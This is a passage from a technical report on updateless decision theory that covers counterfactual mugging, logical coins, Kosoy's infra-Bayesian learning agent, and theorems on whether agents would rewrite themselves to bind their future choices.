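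The same-coin case supports Soto. With f(t) = t/100, the agent pays in 99 weeks and refuses in the rest. Each payment costs $100 on tails and each refusal costs $10,000 on heads, so the mixture only divides the losses between the branches. The fresh-coin case is more favorable to Demski. The agent loses nothing by updating on old tosses, because Omega's payments for those rounds are already settled, and it keeps paying because it hasn't updated on the new toss. Over many rounds, it can therefore learn from the past and still earn an average of $4,950 a round.

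That success depends on Omega asking soon enough after each toss. For any f, an Omega could toss the coin in one week and ask for the money only after the agent has updated on the result. If f(t) = t/100, the agent will refuse an Omega that tosses in the first week and asks in the hundredth, so it would have missed the $10,000 had the coin landed heads. With a slower f, the agent would still pay this Omega but would also take longer to get rid of any lizards.

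Soto concluded that people should work less on the general theory and more on their own circumstances, by studying which kinds of update tend to be safe in the actual world. He expected this work to be messier and less formal. Demski was more interested in what sorts of AI people should build, and still expected general theory to help with that.

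## The view that physical and mathematical uncertainty call for different rules

In September 2009, Nesov described a version of the mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of pi, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, finds that it is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on an even digit. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin flip is called a logical coin.

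An agent that hasn't worked out the 10,000th digit of pi can reasonably assign equal probability to both outcomes, and paying then has an expected value of $4,950, as with an ordinary coin. But a coin that landed tails could have landed heads, whereas the digit is the same in every possible world. The agent can also learn the digit just by thinking. These differences have led Demski and Kosoy to consider separate rules for physical and mathematical uncertainty.

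### An impossible branch

With an ordinary coin, Omega can predict the agent's answer by running the agent's program with the input that the coin landed tails. This doesn't work with a logical coin. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know whether the agent would have paid if it had been even. An agent that works out the digit will find that it is odd. In Nesov's version, Omega therefore finds the step in the agent's program that works out the digit, replaces the result with "even" and runs the rest.

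One commenter asked how Omega would do this if it used the number 1 instead of a digit of pi. A program may work out a digit of pi in a single place, but the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything it does, so there is no obvious place to make the edit. The commenter concluded that Omega's answer would be largely arbitrary, and that an agent that knew Omega's method would want to rewrite itself to suit that method. Nesov agreed that the edit would be hard to find, but expected the idea to extend to such cases.

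Dai suggested a way to avoid impossible worlds. If Omega predicts by editing programs, an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is really even or the agent is an edited copy inside Omega's prediction. It should therefore act as if it still didn't know the digit, and pay. This works only if the agent knows Omega predicts this way.

Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a 2012 post by cousin_it, proposed another method. If the digit is odd, both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" can be proved, because anything follows from a false premise. Omega could use whichever statement has the shorter proof. Proving the one that matches what the agent's program does only requires following the program, while proving the other requires working out the digit first. The method fails when the digit is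 easy to work out, because then both proofs are short.

### Thinking longer as a kind of updating

Cousin_it's post gives the case for paying. Someone who builds an AI today and thinks the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even will want the AI to pay later, even after it has seen a proof that the digit is even. To the AI, this will look like a request to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. If it must act as its builder would have wanted, it must keep caring about worlds that it has proved impossible.

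*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which describes a September 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares a slow agent that can't compute the digit, and should pay, with a fast one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1, and should refuse. But if the slow agent had to write a fast one, it would write one that pays. The goal in the notes is a theory that pays in the mugging but still works out the digit when someone offers a plain bet on it. For example, a bet that wins $100 on an even digit and loses $100 on an odd one is worth nothing to an agent that doesn't know the digit. An agent that works it out first can turn down the bet when the digit is odd, which makes the offer worth $50 on average.

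The workshop's answer was an algorithm that gives weight to several mathematical theories, including contradictory ones such as ordinary arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi. It estimates the results of its choices by sampling proofs in these theories, and it chooses which program to run rather than which action to take. It can therefore choose a program that works out the digit for the bet but pays in the mugging regardless of the digit.

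Finding a prior that stays fixed while the agent thinks is harder. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, considers a logical inductor, which improves its probabilities for mathematical statements as it computes. Early on, it assigns a probability of about one half to the 10^100th binary digit of pi being 1. After about 10^100 steps, that probability is close to 0 or 1, even if we condition on the same few axioms both times. The inductor has learned the digit by computing, so removing the axioms it conditioned on does not restore its earlier uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior, one that takes in no new mathematical facts as the agent computes it more precisely, yet is rich enough for the agent to choose good policies.

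Demski proposed a compromise in December 2017, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent thinks for a short time, chooses a policy and then follows it, however much it later works out. It pays on a logical coin if the coin is too hard to compute in that time. The policy can also have the agent think longer before acting when that would help.

### Demski's uncomfortable division

By 2019, Demski doubted that this was enough. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* he wrote that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is meant to avoid. But an agent that chooses its policy after little thought will often choose badly. Its early beliefs would at least have to reflect their own unreliability, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs.

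Demski found a related difficulty when updateless agents interact with each other. Each wants to settle its policy first so that the other has to respond to it, which he described as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". To predict each other well, the agents need experience of similar games, even if they only imagine playing them. Learning from imagined games requires the agents to update on mathematical facts, but not on anything they observe.

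He concluded that being updateless still seemed wise for empirical facts but did not seem to make sense for logical ones. He was uncomfortable with treating them so differently and suspected that there was no clean division between them. Commenters on cousin_it's post had already given examples of why the two are hard to separate. One commenter imagined a safe that hides a physical fact and opens with the solution to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem is ignorant of both facts for the same reason.

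In another example, Omega tosses an ordinary coin to decide whether to ask for money on an even or an odd digit. Suppose the agent already knows that the digit is 8, and the coin picks "even". The agent loses only because of the toss, so an agent that is updateless only about physical facts should pay. If Omega had picked "even" without tossing a coin, the same agent should refuse, even though the request and the agent's knowledge of the digit would be the same.

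Demski suggested that an agent might "learn to be updateless". Its designers would look for properties of a good learner that lead it to the right answer in the problems UDT gets right, rather than have it try to follow UDT with a fixed prior. He didn't say what those properties were. He thought this approach might also help agents coordinate, because policies learned from the same reality would be more likely to match.

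He returned to logical coins in 2024. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he asks readers who would happily keep paying forever because of a single coin toss to imagine instead that Omega comes every week because of the same binary digit of pi. He expects them to find it harder to keep paying for the sake of a world that contradicts mathematics.

### Keeping the prior for physics and learning mathematics

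In a comment on the 2024 essay, Kosoy made a distinction that Demski had been reluctant to make. She thinks an agent should stick to its prior about physics but learn about logic from experience.

Her reason is that mistakes in the two areas have different consequences. The world may contain traps, so an agent can't learn physical hypotheses in general and has to rely on its prior about them. But it can run a program as often as it likes, and a wrong guess about the output only wastes computing time. With enough computing power, it can therefore learn about computable mathematics by trial and error, as long as it can ignore the side effects of running programs.

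Learning mathematics also helps the agent act on its physical prior. Calculating the best policy under that prior often takes too long to finish, but an agent that learns to predict such calculations gets closer to the policy that an updateless agent with unlimited computing power would choose. In the 2019 exchange with Demski, she gave an example of how thinking can replace observation. An agent may learn quickly that some part of its world behaves like a short program that is slow to run. In its spare time, it can discover that a longer program gives the same answers faster. Learning the longer program directly would have taken far more observations.

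The proposal belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel developed from infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explained on AXRP that an agent of this kind describes the universe from no particular point of view and then looks for places where its own program is running. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about the results of computations. On this view, a physical theory means nothing without beliefs about computable mathematics. Kosoy has since renamed the approach Formal Computational Realism, to bring it closer to the terms academic philosophers use.

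*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) restates the theory and drops a requirement that every hypothesis allow that the universe might run every computation. In both versions, an agent can't be confident of a result that nothing in the universe computes. For example, it can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing works out 7 × 9 or depends on the answer.

### An agent in three parts

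Kosoy divides the agent into a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller. The Simulator is a computer that runs whatever programs the Learner requests, such as a rough simulation of how a plan would turn out. The Learner analyzes the results for a certain time and then writes a program. The Controller runs that program in the outside world, receiving observations and choosing actions. The Learner receives no observations from the outside world.

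The Learner often has to choose its experiments at random. If it always tested the same cases, a hypothesis could fit those cases and fail everywhere else, and Murphy, the agent's imaginary opponent, would exploit this.

Let μ be the Learner's method, τ its thinking time and Θ a hypothesis about mathematics. Write L(μ, τ, Θ) for the loss that the agent expects if Θ is true, with the physical uncertainty weighed by its prior. In simplified form, Kosoy's condition is that for every Θ in the hypothesis class,

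(1/N) × Σ [L(μ, τ, Θ) − min over π of L(π, τ, Θ)] ≤ ε(Θ, N),

where the sum runs over thinking times τ from 0 to N − 1, and ε tends to zero as N grows. The minimum is the loss of the best policy π for that thinking time. The agent's average regret must therefore vanish as it gets more time to think, whichever mathematical hypothesis is true. Her full condition is stricter, because it scales ε by how likely a copy of the agent is to exist, so that regret is low even given that it exists.

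The formula combines physical possibilities inside L, so a policy can accept a loss in one possibility to gain in another. Mathematical hypotheses are outside L, and the agent must do well under each one separately, so a gain under a false hypothesis can't make up for a loss under the true one.

Kosoy admits that the condition departs from updatelessness in two other ways. It leaves out the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, and it evaluates the agent by its decisions, with little penalty for small probabilities of bad ones. She defends both by appealing to Yudkowsky's notion of a fair problem. She also suspects that an agent facing an Omega that reads its probabilities will come to act as functional decision theory recommends, if Omega's behaviour changes smoothly with those probabilities and the problem repeats often enough.

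An agent that ignores side effects may cause ordinary physical harm, or it may simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to suffer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents it as a strength of the theory that its agents would use rougher estimates instead of such simulations. Kosoy's Learner lacks that protection during training, because learning requires unlimited experiments.

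### The same digit and new digits

Kosoy concludes that her agent, as its thinking time grows, would refuse a logical mugging that repeats indefinitely on the same coin. She also concludes that it would accept one that uses a new coin every round or every k rounds. She doesn't derive these conclusions, but the simplified condition shows roughly where they come from.

Suppose Omega keeps using the 10,000th digit of pi, and Θ includes the fact that it is even. The odd branch then gets no weight, and the best policy is to refuse. An agent that always pays has a regret of $100 at every thinking time, so its average regret never falls. To lower it, the agent has to stop paying once it has had time to learn the digit.

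Now suppose that Omega uses a different digit for each thinking time, always one the agent can't work out in time. Let Θ be the hypothesis that half of these digits are even, in no pattern the agent can find. Even and odd digits now both count inside L, just as both sides of a physical coin do. Always refusing has a regret of $4,950 each time, so the agent has to learn to pay.

This explanation depends on which hypotheses the class contains. Suppose it also contained one that gave the 10,000th digit even odds. An agent that pays a fraction f of the time would have an average regret of $4,950(1 − f) under that hypothesis and $100f under the one on which the digit is even. No f makes both small, so the class would be unlearnable for the same reason as the class of W1 and W0 in the same-coin case. Refusing on the old digit therefore requires a class without hypotheses that give it even odds,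 while paying on new digits requires hypotheses under which they are random.

The table compares Kosoy's agent with two others that are certain Omega keeps its promise. The UDT agent has a fixed prior over mathematical facts as well as physical ones, and the Eventual Learning agent updates on each observation after a long delay.

| | UDT | Eventual Learning | Kosoy's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physical toss, used for ever | Pays for ever | Pays, then stops | Pays for ever |
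| One digit of pi, used for ever | Pays for ever | Pays, then stops | Stops once it learns the digit |
| A new toss or a new digit each time | Pays | Pays | Pays |

Kosoy writes that this arguably resolves the tension between updatelessness and learning that Demski observed. It does so for logical coins if the details work out, but the top row shows that in Demski's original story the agent still pays every week forever on one toss of a physical coin. Lizard World is also a physical possibility, so an agent that sees it is on Earth still gives the lizards' reward its original weight. Kosoy can reply that traps rule out any general guarantee about physics, so the agent has to trust its prior there. But someone who shares Demski's worry about broad priors will still want to know how to choose that prior.

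### When is a logical coin new?

Two tosses of a physical coin are separate events, but it is less clear when two mathematical facts are separate. Omega could ask in week n whether the 10,000th digit of pi, plus 2n, is even. The question would be different every week, but the answer would always be the same.

Another test is whether the agent could have worked out the answer in time, as in Demski's policy selection. Suppose an agent can work out 1,000 more digits of pi each day, and on day n it follows the policy it would have chosen on day log₂ n. If Omega always uses the 5,000th digit, the agent knows it by day 5, so it refuses from day 32 onwards. If Omega uses digit number 1,000n on day n, the agent doesn't yet know that digit on day log₂ n, so it always pays. The result of this test for a given digit therefore depends on how fast the agent computes.

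The two ideas conflict if Omega uses successive digits of 1/7, which is 0.142857 with those six digits repeating. The agent soon learns the pattern and can predict every later digit. Three of every six digits are odd. If Omega rewards the agent on odd digits for being one that would have paid had it known the digit was even, a payer earns $29,700 every six visits, or $4,950 a visit, and can see the money arriving. An agent that refuses whenever it knows the digit is even earns nothing. Predictability would therefore be a poor test for an agent that wants the money, but a test that requires only varied results would have the agent pay on digits it knew in advance were even.

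Kosoy's verdict holds only for "an appropriate definition of 'new'", which she doesn't supply. She leaves it to further research to find exactly when her agent's behaviour converges to an updateless agent's. She believes, but hasn't proved, that her condition implies something like Eventual Learning. Because her agent keeps its prior about physical tosses, the result would presumably have to concern what it learns by computing.

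## Whether an agent that updates would want to bind itself

An Eventual Learning agent pays on a single toss for a while, then stops taking the heads branch into account. The imaginary critic in Demski's 2024 essay objects that this agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning its later choices go against what it wanted earlier. Before the toss, it would rather be unable to change its mind, so if it can rewrite its own program, it will, and it will then stop updating.

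### What binding is worth before the toss

Suppose an agent that updates is certain it is in W1 and hears of the game before Omega tosses the coin. It knows it would refuse to pay on tails, so Omega would pay it nothing on heads, and the game is worth $0 to it. If it binds itself to pay, the game is worth the usual $4,950, so it would pay up to that much for a device that forces it to pay on tails. Once it has seen tails, it would pay up to $100 to get rid of the device. A UDT agent would pay nothing to get the device before the toss or to get rid of it after seeing tails.

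The wiki entry by abramdemski and JoshuaFox compares this kind of inconsistency to impatience. Someone may value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer the $200 when both dates are a year later. In the mugging, the agent's tastes stay the same and only its probabilities change.

Updating slowly delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In the same-coin case, an Eventual Learning agent that will stop paying after 99 weeks and values each week at 99.9 per cent of the week before would pay up to about $4.5 million at the start to prevent itself from ever updating on the toss.

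The argument is weaker in Nesov's problem, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The agent could have made a general commitment earlier, but if it thought its chance of ever meeting Omega was one in a million, that commitment was worth about half a cent. An agent that rewrites itself today also keeps today's beliefs as its prior, so it will pay on later tosses but still refuse an Omega whose coin it has already seen land tails. And if Omega bases its prediction on a scan it made of the agent last week, an agent that considers only what its actions cause has no reason to bind itself today.

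Some philosophers see no problem here. On their view, paying is the best policy, refusing is the best act, and UDT answers only the question about policies. *Coherent Care* (Demski 2026) quotes William MacAskill, who holds that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when one should be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski rejects this compromise because he thinks an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose.

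He also separates decision theory as advice to someone facing a choice from decision theory as a guide to designing agents. A designer has to choose between a program that pays and one that refuses, and before the toss the one that pays is better. An adviser can't offer that gain to an agent that has already seen tails. Dynamic inconsistency therefore counts heavily against designing agents to update, but much less against refusing once the coin has landed.

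### Would UDT leave itself unchanged?

Demski replied to his critic that nobody had proved that UDT agents would not modify themselves either. He also expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself out of ignorance, because such a prior contains so many nonsensical possibilities. He argued that if he could see that UDT has trouble learning, a rational agent could see it too.

An example invented for this report shows how ignorance could have this effect. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1 per cent probability to the existence of lizards who pay $1 million to any agent that has replaced its program with one that updates. The expected value of their offer is $10,000, while that of a mugging on Earth is about $4,900, so the UDT agent rewrites itself and then refuses to pay Omega. It is harder to see how noticing its trouble with learning could lead the agent to rewrite itself, because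 it judges every rewrite by its prior, and by that prior its current policy is the best one.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove the missing theorem. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski (2024) notes that requiring tiling rules out most existing decision theories.

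Their first theorem concerns the version of UDT that compares whole policies. It assumes that two policies have the same expected utility if they lead to the same behaviour once any self-modifications have taken effect. Every policy that includes rewriting oneself then has the same expected utility as one that leads to the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the mugging, "rewrite yourself before the toss so that you pay" and "pay when asked" both have an expected value of $4,950. The assumption fails in the lizard example because the lizards reward the rewriting itself.

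Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because one calculation selects the entire policy and the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises. So they also studied the older version of UDT, which settles each observation separately, and found that an agent using that version can have a reason to bind itself.

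In the earlier example, an agent gets money only if it would make the same choice whichever way a coin lands. The older version of UDT may take $10 because it expects to take $10 in the other branch. It would do better to force itself to take $20 in both branches.

The theorem for this version has to assume there are no such traps. It also allows each self-modification to change only one response, and it requires the agent to value a later choice at least as highly as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

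Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. The earlier paper had a class of self-modifying actions that always worked. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation. An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to let the agent's errors about its later choices shrink as it learns. Demski and Soto have worked out a version of UDT for agents with limited computing power, but did not get a stability theorem from it.

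### When a later choice is evidence of different things

The theorems don't cover a case that Finnveden uses in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* to argue that an evidential agent would not make itself updateless. Alice and Bob each build a machine, and the machines then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other builder $10. Each builder can make a machine that always keeps its money or an updateless one that uses the builder's own prior.

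Alice thinks that two updateless machines would almost certainly act alike, and that Bob has a 50 per cent chance of building one. She also thinks that her choice of machine gives her no evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine will do. Nobody in the example can observe or predict anybody else.

An updateless machine built by Alice would send the money, because it compares −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 for sending with $0 for keeping. But Alice expects Bob's machine to send her $10 half the time whatever she builds, so to her the updateless machine is worth $4 and one that keeps its money is worth $5. She therefore builds the one that keeps its money. If Bob reasons the same way, both end up with nothing, although two updateless machines would have earned them $9 each.

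Finnveden concludes that an evidential agent wants a successor that benefits the agents correlated with the original agent's choice, regardless of what the successor's choices are correlated with. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay thought that the argument probably extends to an agent that is already updateless. The agent's decisions today and tomorrow are different, and by its own prior, tomorrow's decision may be evidence about things that today's is not. From today's perspective, it is bad for tomorrow's self to act on that evidence.

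Demski answered that every stability theorem depends on assumptions, so we should ask under what assumptions UDT is stable. To rule out this case, it seemed to him that we would need to assume that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that forces it. He called this a big assumption, but the kind he would expect to need. Yudkowsky had said that such theorems must assume a world that responds only to an agent's policy, not to the "rituals of cognition" behind it.

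The commenter agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it generally holds. Suppose a human can either decide now whether to program an AI to take some action, or let the AI decide a thousand years later, on a computer the size of Jupiter. The human's decision would probably correlate mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, while the AI's would probably correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski replied that he uses such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if an agent still chose its successor sensibly when the assumptions failed, and he thought it quite plausible that UDT needs generalising.

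The 2025 theorems don't resolve the commenter's doubt, because their fairness assumptions exclude Alice's case. Those assumptions require building a machine that keeps its money to have the same value as the machine's own decision to keep it. For Alice, building the machine is worth $5, but an updateless machine values its decision to keep the money at $0.

The mugging differs from Alice's game in that Omega predicts the agent. If Omega rewards anyone who will pay on tails, whether or not they have bound themselves, an agent that binds itself to pay gets the $10,000 on heads as reliably as one that would pay anyway, and binding is still worth $4,950 before the toss. So Finnveden's example doesn't weaken the case for binding oneself to pay Omega, but it does count against the stronger claim that the agent would become updateless in every other way too. The agent's successor might pay predictors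 and still send nothing to machines that resemble the successor but did not resemble the original agent.

### Which agents gain nothing by binding themselves

In 2025 Kosoy proposed judging decision theories by whether their followers gain from precommitment. She had previously used functional decision theory as her standard, although she thinks it is ill-defined. It relies on what would follow if the agent's policy were different, and she thinks it is unclear how to make that precise. In her precommitment games, an agent may bind itself to a policy at the start, after which it makes no further decisions. A theory is stable in a game if at least one of the policies it ranks best involves no binding.

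Her results differ in how many problems they cover:

- Evidential decision theory is stable in formally causal problems. In these, any history that fits two policies is equally likely under both.
- Causal decision theory is stable if binding affects the outcome only by fixing the agent's later decisions. Kosoy replaced her first treatment of this case after finding a fault in it.
- Idealised DDT, the limiting form of her own rule, is stable in pseudocausal problems, where outcomes cannot depend on decisions in situations of probability zero. When a game meets the evidential or the causal condition, its translation into DDT's terms is pseudocausal, and there even ordinary DDT is stable without repetition.

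Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not formally causal. The history "heads, rewarded" is consistent with both paying and refusing, but its probability is one half for an agent that pays and zero for one that refuses. Here is what an agent gains on average by binding itself before the predictor acts, using the earlier payoffs for each problem.

| | Causal | Evidential | Idealised DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
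| Newcomb's problem, predictor right 99 per cent of the time | $979,000 | $0 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | $0 | $990 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |

An agent that follows idealised DDT also benefits from binding itself in some problems. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, it assigns a worst-case loss of $1 million to every policy that leaves it unbound, but only $1,000 to binding itself to take only the full box. Kosoy would rather leave this problem out of the tests for a good agent.

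The more serious limit for learning is that she thinks idealised DDT is incompatible with it. She expects ordinary DDT, which is compatible with learning, to have a similar guarantee when pseudocausal problems repeat, but she has not stated or proved one. So nobody has yet shown that a learner facing repeated muggings would gain nothing by binding itself.

### What an agent can bind itself to

These calculations assume that the agent describes its situation correctly. In *Coherent Care*, Demski calls a problem calibrated, roughly, if the agent's beliefs after each observation match what actually happens in such cases. He argues that UDT is optimal in every calibrated problem, but only when it is given the right prior for that problem. After seeing tails, an agent that updates can forget how the coin was weighted, but a UDT agent still needs to know, because with Nesov's payoffs paying is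 the better policy only if the chance of heads was above 1 in 101. Demski considers this a real drawback of UDT.

An agent that binds itself has the same disadvantage, since it can commit only to what looks best by its present beliefs, and rewriting itself locks in its errors about Omega along with its plan. In the same-coin case, an agent that gives W1 a probability of 2 per cent will bind itself to pay for ever even if it is in W0, and one that starts at half a per cent will decline even if it is in W1.

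With a fresh coin each round, the agent can bind itself to a plan that depends on what it learns. It might commit to testing Omega by paying until the first heads, which costs about $100 on average in W0. Even an agent that gives W1 one chance in ten thousand should adopt this plan if it expects more than about 200 rounds. Its initial doubt about Omega does little harm, because it has decided in advance which evidence will overturn that doubt.

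Choosing that evidence can be difficult, as a variant of the mugging from Demski and colleagues shows. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. Omega asks the agent for $10 if that toss lands tails, and gives it $100 on heads if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing exactly these demonstrations. The agent should then use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of tails is below 10/11. If nine demonstrations all land tails, the chance is exactly 10/11, and a tenth tails would make refusing better.

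Now suppose Omega rewards the agent with a probability equal to its chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. Agreeing to pay after any one set of demonstrations then raises the chance of a reward after every other set, so the agent should pay regardless of which demonstrations it has seen. An agent that binds itself before it knows which prediction method Omega uses has to use its prior to decide whether the demonstrations will count.

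An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was worthwhile because, as Demski and colleagues point out, it never sees all the consequences at any finite time. They therefore expect realistic theorems to keep some limits on self-modification. In 2019, Kosoy suggested commitments that expire, which let the agent compare results before it binds itself again.

Demski has also suggested storing the prior alongside the agent's current beliefs, so that the agent could revise the prior as it learns. Such an agent would bind its later self to choose by a prior without specifying which one. It would have to trust that self to revise the prior well, and none of the 2025 theorems covers that kind of trust. In February 2026, Demski was still gathering ideas for his next theorem.
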